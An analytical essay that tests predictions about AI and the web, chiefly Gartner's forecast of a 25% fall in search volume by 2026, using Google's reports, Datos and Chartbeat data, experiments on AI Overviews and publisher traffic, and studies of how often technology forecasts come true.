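In July 2025 The Economist ran an article headlined "AI is killing the web. Can anything save it?" That September, Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which provides security and other services to websites, told a Fortune conference that AI "answer engines" made it harder for sites to attract visitors. Prince argued that Google had once copied pages and sent readers to them in return, whereas an AI system can answer readers directly.

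Prince's argument is about referral traffic, and losing clicks to AI answers could badly hurt publishers even if people kept using web pages. AI Overviews appear on a web page. So does ChatGPT when people use it in a browser, and its website was among the most visited in the world in 2025. Counting people who use these products as leaving the Web would repeat the problem with the YouTube traffic in Wired's chart. The more serious claim is that a few large sites will keep their readers while independent sites lose theirs.

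Zeldman, a web designer, thinks AI can't destroy the Web because AI systems need its pages as a source of information, and a parasite that kills its host dies too. This gives AI companies as a group a reason to want the Web to survive, but it doesn't give any one of them much reason to pay for it, because each benefits from the pages whether or not it helps to support them. AI companies could also buy material directly from a few large publishers and let the smaller ones close.

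Google's figures on the size of the Web don't settle the matter either. Pichai said in May 2025 that the number of pages Google could index had grown by 45% since 2023. But software can now write pages very cheaply, so their number could keep rising while fewer people wrote or read them. This makes a page count a poor test of AI's effect. It was also a poor test of Kelly and Wolf's prediction, because they expected pages to multiply as the browser declined.

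Agents also make readers harder to count. OpenAI's Dots can open web pages on a person's behalf, so a site may record a visit when no human has seen the page. That may suit a hotel if the agent books a room, but a newspaper that relies on display advertising earns nothing from showing a banner to software.

A forecaster who predicts that AI will end the Web could make the claim checkable by naming a measure that avoids these problems. One possibility is the time people spend on websites outside the hundred largest, recorded by software on the phones and computers of a volunteer panel. The forecaster might predict that this time will fall by half between 2025 and 2030. The same firm would have to measure both years in the same way, counting pages that people open inside apps but not pages that only their agents open.

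## Did AI chatbots cut search by a quarter by 2026?

Gartner forecast a 25% fall in "traditional" search by 2026. In October 2026 Google reported that the number of queries it handles was growing faster than at any time in the past five years. But Google has rebuilt much of its search engine around generated answers since the forecast. How badly Gartner missed, and on one reading whether it missed at all, depends on whether searches that return those answers count as traditional.

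### What Gartner forecast and left open

On February 19, 2024, Gartner predicted that "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" by 2026 and that chatbots and other "virtual agents" would take market share from search marketing. Gartner analyst Alan Antin reasoned in the press release that generative AI tools were becoming "substitute answer engines". For example, someone who asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken doesn't need to ask Google too.

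That is a good argument about one query, but it doesn't explain the 25% figure. To calculate that, Gartner had to estimate how many queries a chatbot could answer, how fast people would switch, and how many new questions they would ask. The press release includes none of these estimates and refers clients to a separate report.

Gartner didn't say which search engines it meant. Google was the obvious one, but Bing already had a chatbot, and people also search on Amazon and YouTube. Gartner also didn't define "traditional," which became a problem within three months of the prediction, when Google began showing AI Overviews to the public in May 2024.

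The required rate of decline also depends on whether "by 2026" means the first or last day of that year. From the day of the forecast, search volume had to fall by about 14% a year to meet the earlier deadline and by a little under 10% a year to meet the later one.

### The doubts in 2024

Datos, which sells records of the pages that a large panel of devices opens, checked the forecast soon after it appeared. Its *Predicted 25% Drop In Search Volume Remains Unclear* compared visits to four sites during 2023. Google's share of those visits fell from 91.5% at the start of the year to 90.7% at the end. OpenAI's share reached 3.1% in the spring and then settled between 1.1% and 1.4%. Datos found "almost no indication" that search was heading for a 25% decline.

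The required growth rate supports the same conclusion. If total visits stay constant, chatbots' share must grow from 1.3% at the end of 2023 to 25%. Reaching 25% by the end of 2026 requires the log odds of that share to rise by 1.08 a year, more than twice the rate that Ng's forecast about speech and images needed. Reaching it by the start of 2026 requires a rise of 1.62 a year.

Datos's view that ChatGPT was a novelty did not hold up, though. Datos had found that the typical visitor to OpenAI's site tried it a few times and then lost interest, but by October 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The doubters underestimated chatbots but were still closer than Gartner on search, because people could use chatbots a lot and still search a lot.

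### What Google has reported

Google says that its AI features add queries. In the autumn of 2025, it reported that total queries were growing faster than in the previous quarter, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. A year later, Sundar Pichai credited the company's AI investments for the five-year record in query growth. Abu-Fadel (2026) pointed out in *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace* that Pichai gave neither a growth rate nor a total number of searches. Outsiders therefore know that queries are growing, but not by how much.

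Google's search and related advertising brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12% more than a year earlier (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Growth has slowed from 19% in the first quarter (Pichai, *Q1 2026 earnings call*, 2026) and 17% in the second. Google said one reason was that AI Mode earns less from advertising, according to Southern's *Google Search Growth Slows Again, AI Mode Is Partly Why* (2026).

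The company's quarterly filing attributes the 12% revenue growth to 8% more ad clicks than a year earlier and a 4% higher price per click (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Clicks grew 11% over the first nine months of the year, so they must have grown about 12% or 13% in the first half. Growth in ad clicks was slowing while growth in queries sped up, which makes revenue a poor stand-in for search volume. Still, it would be strange for ad clicks to rise at all if a quarter of searches had vanished. The click figures also include ads in Gmail, Google Maps and the Play store.

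Google wants investors to believe that AI helps its main business, so its choice of measure deserves some suspicion. A false statement on an earnings call would invite lawsuits, but Google can decide what counts as a query. Someone who once typed "best running shoes" and opened three links may now ask AI Mode the same thing and follow up twice, which would be three queries instead of one if Google counts each follow-up.

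Follow-up prompts in AI Mode may explain a good part of the reported growth in Google searches, but they couldn't hide a fall of a quarter. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, reports that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of Google searches in October 2026, based on data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic. The average number of prompts per session had more than doubled since January. If half of all AI Mode queries were extra follow-ups, they would have added about 3.5% to Google's total.

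### What the independent panels recorded

*State of Search*, a quarterly report that Datos publishes with Rand Fishkin of the audience research company SparkToro, covers tens of millions of desktop users in the United States, the European Union and Britain. In the last quarter of 2025, traditional search made up about 10% of these users' web activity, while AI tools had grown from 0.42% to 0.77% (PPC Land, 2026). In the next edition, which ran to March 2026, AI tools were still under 2%. Even at 2%, they would have made up only a sixth of the combined activity on search engines and AI tools.

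One figure from the same panel is much closer to Gartner's prediction. Google searches per American desktop user fell by nearly 20% in a year, according to MarTech's *Google searches per U.S. user down nearly 20%*, although the number of users held up. Earlier, in the third quarter of 2025, Datos had found users making 90 to 110 Google searches a month with "no structural decline", in the words of PPC Land. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, since going from 110 to 90 is an 18% drop and a single quarter is too short to show a yearly trend.

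Total search volume can rise even if searches per desktop user fall by 20%. Suppose a third of searches happen on desktop computers and fall by 20%, while those on phones rise by 15%. The total would rise by about 3%. The cause of the desktop fall is also uncertain. The most likely explanation in the Datos report was that AI answers and instant results save people from searching again. Gartner expected chatbots to cause the decline, but if those answers came from Google's own results page, users had not left for a chatbot.

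Google has lost share on desktop computers, but mostly to older companies. In March 2026 SparkToro published a count of searches on 41 sites, including shops and social networks, in which Google held 73.7%. PPC Land (2026) reported that the gains went to Amazon, Bing, YouTube and a group of smaller sites. ChatGPT's share slipped slightly, even though people made more searches on it. SparkToro also found that the proportion of devices visiting ChatGPT each month grew during 2025 and then flattened.

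Desktop panels miss phone searches and people who use ChatGPT's phone app, so they undercount both search and chatbot use. Datos' *State of Search Q2 2026* (2026), the newest edition, covers AI Mode as well as separate chatbots, which helps with a question the forecast left open, but it relies on the same kind of data.

Nobody can directly count the queries that moved to chatbots. Google and Bing tell advertisers how often people search for a given phrase, but the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants publish nothing similar. Fishkin (2026) complained about this in *We Analyzed 118,000 ChatGPT Prompts from 12,000+ Users to Answer* and had to rely on conversations that volunteers shared. These averaged 2.8 prompts each, and it's not obvious whether such a conversation replaces one search, three or none.

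### The searches that left Safari

The best-known evidence for Gartner's prediction came from Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, who testified on May 7, 2025, in the US government's case over Google's search monopoly. Cue said that searches in Safari, Apple's browser, had fallen for the first time in April, and attributed this to people using AI. Shares in Google's parent company fell more than 7% that day.

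Google replied within hours that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Both statements can be true, because iPhone owners also search in Google's app and in Chrome. For example, if 80 of every 100 Google queries from Apple devices came through Safari, and those fell by 2% while the other 20 grew by 10%, the total would rise to 100.4.

Apple had its own reason to stress the threat from AI. Google had paid it about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, and the judge was considering whether to ban such payments. A judge who thought AI was already weakening Google might see less need to intervene. The fall was probably real, since Cue was under oath and Apple can count searches in its own browser. It showed that search volume could fall in one place, which many people had doubted. But it was a first dip in one browser, and Cue gave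 no percentage, so it is far from showing that search fell by a quarter.

### One study, two opposite headlines

In July 2026 the marketing agency Fractl and Search Engine Land published a test of the forecast that seemed to prove it both right and wrong. Fractl used 1,010,848 search phrases, or keywords, each with at least 10,000 searches a month. They covered 379 brands in eight industries and together accounted for 35.4 billion searches a month. The volumes were estimates from Semrush, which sells search marketing data. Semrush also owns Datos, so the keyword study and the panels aren't entirely independent.

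Fractl compared keywords' search volume in April 2026 with their volume a year earlier and grouped them by whether it had changed by more than 15%. The last row of the table and the shares of volume are calculated from Fractl's published totals.

| Keywords | Number | Monthly searches | Share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost more than 15% | 285,489 | 10.29 billion | 29% |
| Gained more than 15% | 140,835 | 10.31 billion | 29% |
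| Changed by 15% or less | 584,524 | 14.8 billion | 42% |

Fractl announced that the decline in search had reached 29%, so Gartner's 25% had "already been surpassed". But the 29% is the share of search volume on keywords that declined, not how far they declined. Growing keywords account for just as much volume, so the same method would also show that search had grown by 29%.

The study's other headline was that search is "essentially flat". Fractl got this by subtracting the 10.29 billion searches on declining keywords from the 10.31 billion on growing ones, which leaves 16.8 million before rounding. This compares the sizes of the two groups without measuring how much either changed. For example, if daily searches for "car insurance" fell from 150 to 100 while those for "pet insurance" rose from 80 to 100, total searches would drop from 230 to 200, or 13%. Fractl's first method would give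 a 50% decline, because half of the remaining volume is on a declining keyword. Its second would give no change, because 100 minus 100 is zero.

Fractl reported that the declining keywords lost 41% on average. If this also holds when keywords are weighted by volume, and the 10.29 billion searches are what remained in April 2026, these keywords had 17.4 billion searches a year earlier and lost about 7.2 billion. The growing keywords would have had to more than triple, from about 3.2 billion to 10.3 billion, to make up for that loss. If they grew by 50% instead, and the middle group didn't change, the total fell by about 9%.

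Fractl did not publish the average gain, so nobody can tell which of these outcomes occurred. In the worst case, where every growing keyword gained only 15% and every keyword in the middle group lost 15%, the total fell by 19%. That is less than the 25% drop Gartner predicted, and Fractl's data covered only one of the years in the forecast.

Searches for a list of popular phrases can also fall while total search volume grows. People who write longer questions are more likely to word them in a way nobody else has, and Google reported that the average AI Mode query is three times as long as a traditional one. If someone types a 20-word question instead of "running shoes", that search no longer counts towards the list's total, even though the person is still using Google.

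Other writers repeated whichever headline they preferred. PPC Land (2026) reported that search volume on these keywords "declined 29 percent over the past year", but explained in the same paragraph that total demand hadn't shrunk. Later that month, Collins (2026) used a study with the same publication date to argue in *AI Is Not Killing Google* that Gartner had been wrong.

Fractl's study also included a more useful survey of 1,004 American consumers. About 70% said they used AI tools more than a year earlier, but only 17% said they used traditional search engines less. If those 17% had given up search engines completely, search volume would have fallen by 17%, assuming everyone had searched equally often and nobody else changed. Most of them presumably only cut back. However, people are poor at remembering how often they search, and nearly half the respondents were millennials.

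The survey's other answers help explain how chatbots can replace some searches without reducing the total number. About 65% of respondents had replaced Google with AI for at least one kind of task, most often how-to guides (32%) and health information (29%). Only 10% had done so for finding a local business. Many of these people evidently still searched as much as before, perhaps because they ask a chatbot to recommend a sofa and then search for a shop that sells it.

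### Did the forecast come true?

On the plainest reading, Gartner predicted that people would make 25% fewer queries on search engines. That had not happened by the start of 2026, and with less than a month of the year left, it won't happen by the end. Google's searches grew, and Google handled about 95% of the desktop searches that Datos recorded on search engines, so the total could not have fallen by more than about 5% even if every rival had closed.

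A stricter reading of the forecast excludes AI Mode, because a conversation with a chatbot isn't traditional search even when Google owns the chatbot. The forecast still fails on this reading. If AI Mode accounts for 6.8% of Google's queries and the total is no lower than in early 2024, the remaining queries have fallen by at most 6.8%, well short of the predicted 25%.

Gartner may instead have meant 25% below the level that search would have reached without chatbots. Google reported at least 2 trillion searches a year in 2016 and more than 5 trillion in 2025, which implies growth of about 11% a year. That rate is rough because both totals are minimums. At that pace, volume would have risen 34% from February 2024 to the end of 2026, and 25% below that is almost exactly the starting level. On this reading, the forecast would be correct if search volume had stayed flat. Google reports growth,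 so the forecast probably missed here as well, but nobody outside the company can calculate by how much.

Gartner correctly predicted that chatbots would gain share but gave no figure for the gain. AI tools accounted for at most 2% in the Datos panel, which suggests that the gain was well short of a quarter, at least on desktop computers.

Public data are not enough to test the narrowest reading, which counts a query as traditional only if Google answers it without generated text. If Google's total had stayed level since the forecast, Gartner would be right if at least a quarter of queries received an AI answer. If the total had grown by 20%, the share would have to be at least 37.5%. Either share is possible, but Google doesn't publish the figure. Traditional and AI search are also getting harder to separate, because by July 2026 Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into what Pichai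 called "one seamless Search experience".

This interpretation could make Gartner's number right, but it fits Antin's reasoning badly. Antin expected people to use a substitute for the search engine. Someone who types a question into Google and reads a generated answer is still using the search engine, although the websites below that answer may lose a visitor.

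## Did websites lose visitors while searches grew?

Publishers lost visitors while searches grew. Chartbeat, whose software counts readers on thousands of publishers' websites, found that page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Google was reporting faster growth in queries at the time. A randomised experiment shows that AI Overviews, the generated answers above Google's links, reduce clicks to websites, but they probably didn't cause the whole fall. Google maintains that the total number of clicks it sends to websites has held steady.

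### How visits can fall while queries rise

The number of visits a search engine sends to websites is a product of two numbers:

visits = queries × clicks per query

Suppose the people of a town make 1,000 queries a day and click an average of 0.6 links per query, which gives websites 600 visits. A year later they make 1,100 queries a day but click 0.5 links per query. Websites now get 550 visits, 8% fewer, although people search 10% more. Queries would have had to grow by 20% to keep visits at 600.

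Clicks per query fall when people can read the answer on the results page. Google has shown sports scores and short facts there for years, and AI Overviews now answer questions that used to require reading an article. As many as 68% of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a publicly available website, according to a SparkToro analysis cited in UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*.

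A search that ends without a click can be bad for websites without being bad for the person searching. Researchers call it "good abandonment" when the person leaves because they already have the answer. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) points out that a click doesn't prove success either, since people also click on pages that turn out to be useless.

### What people did when they saw an AI answer

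The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recorded the browsing of 900 adults in March 2025, with their consent. It published the main result that July in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, and *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) later described the method. The participants made 68,879 distinct queries, and about 18% of searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on 1% of visits to pages that had one.

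These figures don't show that overviews put people off clicking, because the pages with and without them answered different queries. Google was more likely to show an overview for long queries and questions, and someone who asks when the next full moon is may never have intended to open a website. Chapekis and colleagues therefore adjusted for the length and wording of each query and for each person's habits. For a five-word query that isn't a question and doesn't contain both a noun and a verb, they estimate that the odds of a click are 44% lower when there is an overview, compared with 51% lower in the unadjusted figures.

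The adjustment can't account for unmeasured differences between searches. "Boiling point of pure water" and "recipe for quick chicken soup" both have five words, but only the second is likely to need a web page. Chapekis and colleagues wrote that they could not make causal claims. Pew also collected the results pages on April 10 and 11, up to six weeks after people had seen them, so it may have recorded overviews that weren't there at the time and missed others that were. Google called the study's methodology flawed and its set of queries skewed.

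### Hiding the overviews at random

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided the problem by randomly choosing who saw the overviews. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 people, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of both groups either noticed no change or weren't sure, so knowing what was being tested is unlikely to have affected their clicks.

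In the revised results that PPC Land reported in June, overviews appeared on 41% of queries, or would have if the extension hadn't removed them. On those queries, people who saw the overview clicked 0.37 outside links per query, about 40% fewer than the 0.62 clicked by people who didn't. On the remaining queries, the two groups behaved alike. Almost all of the loss occurred when the overview was at the top of the page. Links inside overviews supplied only about 8% of clicks.

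The effect on all clicks was smaller because most queries had no overview. The group that saw Google as usual made 0.53 outside clicks per query. Without overviews, they would have made 0.25 more clicks on each of the 41% of queries that had one. That adds about 0.10 clicks per query on average, for a total of 0.63. Overviews therefore reduced clicks by about 16%, and Google users would have to make 19% more queries to cancel that out. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how often the two groups searched.

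Two weeks may be too short to test that last point, though. Google argues that AI answers have taught people to ask more questions, and someone who picked up that habit since 2024 could easily keep it for two weeks without the overviews. The experiment also left out phones. A third group, whom the extension sent to AI Mode for every query, clicked even fewer outside links, 0.36 per query. But so many people left this group or bypassed the extension that Agarwal and Sen treated the result as exploratory.

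### A natural experiment on Wikipedia

Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but didn't bring them to the European Union until 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this delay to compare about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions.

From December 2023 to April 2024, the average English article received 4,222 visits a month from search engines. From May to December 2024 it received 3,559, or 16% fewer. Visits to the German articles also fell, from 624 to 557, or 11%, though few of their readers had seen an AI Overview. The English articles kept 84.3% of their search visits and the German ones 89.2%. Dividing 84.3 by 89.2 gives 94.5%, so the overviews reduced search visits to the English articles by about 5.5%. The same comparison with the French articles gives 4.8%.

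This method, difference-in-differences, can show the effect of the overviews only if English and German traffic would have moved together without them. The two did move together in the five months before the overviews. But anything else that affected English readers more after May 2024, such as ChatGPT spreading faster among them, would distort the estimate.

The loss is smaller than in the field experiment partly because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the entire 5.5% loss, their search visits fell by about 14%. That is an upper estimate because Google introduced overviews in other countries before the end of 2024.

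### What publishers lost

Chartbeat's figures cover more publishers than either study but have no comparison group. Axios reported that over two years, visits from search engines fell by 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views, by 47% at sites with 10,000 to 100,000, and by 22% at larger sites. Axios doesn't explain when Chartbeat sorted the sites by size. Sorting them at the end of the period would make small sites look worse, because a site that dropped from 12,000 daily page views to 8,000 would be counted in the smallest group instead of the middle one.

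AI Overviews alone are unlikely to explain a 60% loss. In the field experiment, an overview at the top of the page cut clicks by just under half. Even a small site that got all its search visitors from queries with an overview at the top would have lost less than 60%, unless overviews hurt small sites more than average.

Google's ranking changes are another possible cause. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that news publishers' visits from unpaid search results were stable from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 until May 2024 and fell afterwards. Google also updated its ranking algorithm in August 2024, so the timing fits both explanations. This finding relies on Semrush estimates, and simulations in *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?* (2026) show that such estimates can exaggerate a fall in traffic or even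 make it look like a rise.

The choice of starting month makes a large difference too. Google search visits to more than 2,500 sites that Chartbeat tracks fell by 33% in the year to November 2025 (Reuters Institute, *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026*, 2026). The same data show a fall of only 21% since May 2023 (Tobitt, *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, 2026). If both figures are right, visits in November 2024 were about 18% higher than in May 2023. November 2024 was the month of an American presidential election, when people look for a lot of news.

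Comparisons that don't start from an election also show a decline. Google search visits to publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's decline (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*). Search supplied 12% of North American publishers' page views in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21% a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*). A smaller share doesn't by itself show that visits from search fell, as Southern (2026) pointed out in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*. But total traffic held up, and if it was exactly level, page views from search fell by 43%.

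Individual companies' figures need the same care. Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but two of those three years came before AI Overviews. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition authority that click-through rates had fallen "as much as 89%" in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). That is the largest drop, and the typical one could be much smaller.

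Sites can also lose search visits without losing the same proportion of readers. Total page views at the publishers Chartbeat measures dropped only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios considered normal for a year without a major election. More people came directly or moved between pages within a site.

### Why Seer's click rates rose

A 2025 study by Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, measured the click-through rate, which is the number of clicks on a link divided by the number of times it appears. Across 3,119 informational queries at 42 organisations, the rate for unpaid results on pages with AI Overviews had fallen 61% since mid-2024.

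Seer Interactive predicted that the decline would continue, but its *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), which covers 53 brands and 2.43 billion appearances, reported that the trend had reversed. The click-through rate on pages with an overview rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 2.4% in February 2026, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews CTR shows early signs of recovery*. The rate on pages without one also rose, from 2.8% in early 2025 to 3.8%.

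Both rates can rise even when people click less, if Google starts showing overviews for more queries. Suppose three queries are equally common. The first has an overview and a click-through rate of 1%. The other two have no overview and rates of 2% and 4%, which average 3%. If Google adds an overview to the second query and its rate drops to 1.5%, the average with an overview rises from 1% to 1.25% and the average without one rises from 3% to 4%, but total clicks fall.

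Seer's results also seem to depend heavily on its sample. The rate for July 2025 was 0.57% in one edition and 1.8% in the next, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026) reports, and that gap is wider than the whole recovery.

Seer also found that pages cited in an overview have a click-through rate of about 2.1%, compared with 0.9% for uncited pages. The citation doesn't necessarily cause the difference, because Google may tend to cite well-known pages that people would click anyway. Seer's researchers acknowledged in 2025 that they couldn't prove causation, MediaPost reported.

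### Google's reply

In August 2025, Liz Reid, then Google's head of search, answered critics in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025). She wrote that total clicks from unpaid results were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning clicks after which people don't quickly return to the results.

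Reid gave no totals, percentages or charts. Search Engine Roundtable also objected to the comparison with the previous year, because AI Overviews had already been running in the United States for several months by August 2024. A comparison with 2023 would be more informative.

The field experiment gives some reason to doubt the claim about quality. If overviews mainly removed worthless clicks, the clicks that remained should have been better than those of people who saw no overviews. Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference between the two groups in how often people pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds or how long they stayed.

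The claim about total clicks is more plausible, even with publishers losing so much. Reid argued that people were moving to forums, videos and podcasts. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which Reddit communities received more comments after exposure to AI Overviews. If publishers got 20 of every 100 clicks from Google and lost 40% of them, they would lose 8 clicks. A 10% gain on the other sites' 80 clicks would make up for that loss.

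Some of Chartbeat's earlier data also supported Google. Search traffic to 565 American and British news sites had been stable for several years, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat*. However, the data included Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles that people see without searching.

Google could settle the argument by publishing its monthly clicks to outside websites since 2023, with publishers shown separately. In December 2026, *How Is AI Really Impacting Google?* (Silverio, 2026) found that Google had still released very little data on how AI had affected search. Site owners can see an AI report in Search Console, Google's tool for checking their own results. Ziff Davis, a large publisher whose visits from unpaid Google results fell by about 37%, pointed to that report in November (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). But the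 report's impressions count how often a site appears, not how often people visit it.

### The right fear about the wrong company

In Newman and Cherubini (2025), *Trends and Predictions 2025*, 74% of the news leaders surveyed worried about losing search traffic to AI answers. A year later, 268 leaders told the Reuters Institute they expected their search traffic to fall by an average of 43% over three years. About a fifth expected to lose more than 75%.

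The average forecast of a 43% fall over three years works out to about 17% a year. Chartbeat measured a 40% fall in the year to July 2026, more than twice that rate, although some of it happened before the survey. At that pace, publishers would lose 78% of their search visits in three years, which is what the gloomiest fifth of leaders expected. The average forecast now looks too small, but one bad year is weak evidence about the next two. The survey also asked leaders about their own companies, so Chartbeat's total for all publishers isn't an exact test of their forecasts.

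Gartner had expected people to abandon search engines for chatbots. So far, publishers seem to have lost more visits from people who kept using Google but clicked less than from people who switched to chatbots. Google search sends publishers 500 times as many visits as ChatGPT does, according to the Reuters Institute. That ratio doesn't measure how many visits publishers lose to ChatGPT, because their records don't show when someone asks a chatbot instead of Google. Studies that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite found that people who adopted chatbots searched less and visited fewer small websites. Chatbots have therefore caused some of the loss, but the growth in Google queries suggests that they caused the smaller part.

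A publisher who misread Gartner's 25% figure as a traffic forecast, as MediaPost's article encouraged, would have budgeted for too small a loss. Gartner's separate forecast for website traffic isn't due until 2028.

Publishers who expected the threat to come from chatbots also chose a defence that didn't protect them from Google. From mid-2023, about three-quarters of the top news publishers told AI companies to keep their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, off their sites. Zhao and Berman estimate that large publishers' weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking the crawlers, compared with publishers that hadn't. Their articles could still appear in AI Overviews, which used the same crawler as ordinary Google search. If publishers had blocked that crawler, they would have lost their remaining search visitors too.

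## How often do technology forecasts come true?

Researchers who checked whole lists of technology forecasts that gave dates found that between a third and a half came true roughly on time. Famous forecasts can't provide a base rate, because people remember them for having failed badly or succeeded brilliantly. Wired's list of its own errors, for instance, contains no correct forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that most arguments on the subject are anecdotal, with supporters of long-range forecasting listing predictions that look prescient and skeptics listing ones that failed.

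Suppose a magazine makes 100 predictions and 50 come true. If its readers remember only nine silly misses and three uncanny hits ten years later, they would put its success rate at 25%. Only someone who checks all 100 predictions would find that the rate was 50%.

### A hundred predictions from 1967

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 ("Okay") or lower. About 45 of the 100 met that standard.

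About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were accurate, but in every other field, fewer than half were. The panel gave some of its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and some of its worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The economist John Kay (1998) made a similar point about the same predictions in *The future is not what it used to be*. He wrote that anyone in 1966 who had projected the recent pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics.

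The 45% figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on average ratings. If four judges thought a forecast was a "Bingo" and four thought it hadn't happened yet, its average would be 2 and it would count as accurate. The judges disagreed most about vague entries, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much higher score. They said that for each innovation some responsible person considered its arrival by 2000 very likely, and that they probably shared this view in 90% to 95% of cases. That could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, or only that they thought most of them had a good chance. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, chose the stronger reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give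 or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one, or a probability of 83%, so they must have thought that each innovation on the main list was likelier than that. On this reading, their forecasts came true about half as often as they expected.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts were no more accurate about their own fields than other people were. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Displacement is an effect, so forecasts of it call for extra caution.

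### How close counts as a hit?

Albright's judges only had to decide whether each forecast had come true by 2000. When forecasts have different due dates, judges also need a rule for how late a forecast can come true and still count as correct.

Carie Mullins, an engineer at the analysis firm Bryce, used one such rule in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), a study that Muehlhauser commissioned. Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the due date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster had given a range of dates, the event had to fall inside it. Analysts looked for at least two independent sources for each outcome, and a second analyst reviewed the verdict.

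The forecasts came from 16 documents, mostly from the 1960s to the 1990s, and looked ahead ten years or more. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts and could check 435. Of these, 152 succeeded, or 35%. The success rate was 37% for the 128 forecasts about technology and 18% for those about the economy. Mullins checked 32 forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book, one of the 16 documents, and 12 of them succeeded.

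The checkers still had to use a lot of judgment. Mullins reports that 41% of the forecasts needed moderate or heavy interpretation. For example, a 1964 report from RAND, a research institute, predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. The US Army had already introduced the bazooka in 1942, so the checkers assumed they had misunderstood the forecast. Wording also made a large difference. Under Mullins's rules, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 counted as true, but a forecast that they would be common by then did not.

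Under the 30% rule, a forecast for 30 years ahead can miss by nine years in either direction and still count as correct, while one for five years ahead can miss by only 18 months. This may be why Mullins found that forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded as often as forecasts for ten. Gartner's prediction of a 25% fall in search volume had at most 34 months to come true, so the rule would allow it ten more, and nobody could call it a failure until about November 2027. Google's queries are growing, so the prediction is unlikely to come true even with the extra time.

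Mullins compared the 35% success rate with random guessing, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time, and concluded that every forecasting method beat guessing. Her figures don't support that, because forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded only 17% of the time in the statistical test. The test could only show that a method was worse than guessing, but Mullins treated every method not shown to be worse as better. Muehlhauser also found the comparison with random guesses unconvincing.

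Her finding that trend analysis beats expert opinion is sounder but rests on few documents. Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from that one RAND report, so the comparison may show only that the report was bad.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study by the same group, reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of sources. It tested nine attributes of a forecast, including its subject and where it was published, and only two made a significant difference. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The project checked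 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). In a larger follow-up, analysts found 2,092 forecasts specific enough to check but could verify only 1,055. The unverified half may have a different success rate, since a technology that never arrived often leaves no record.

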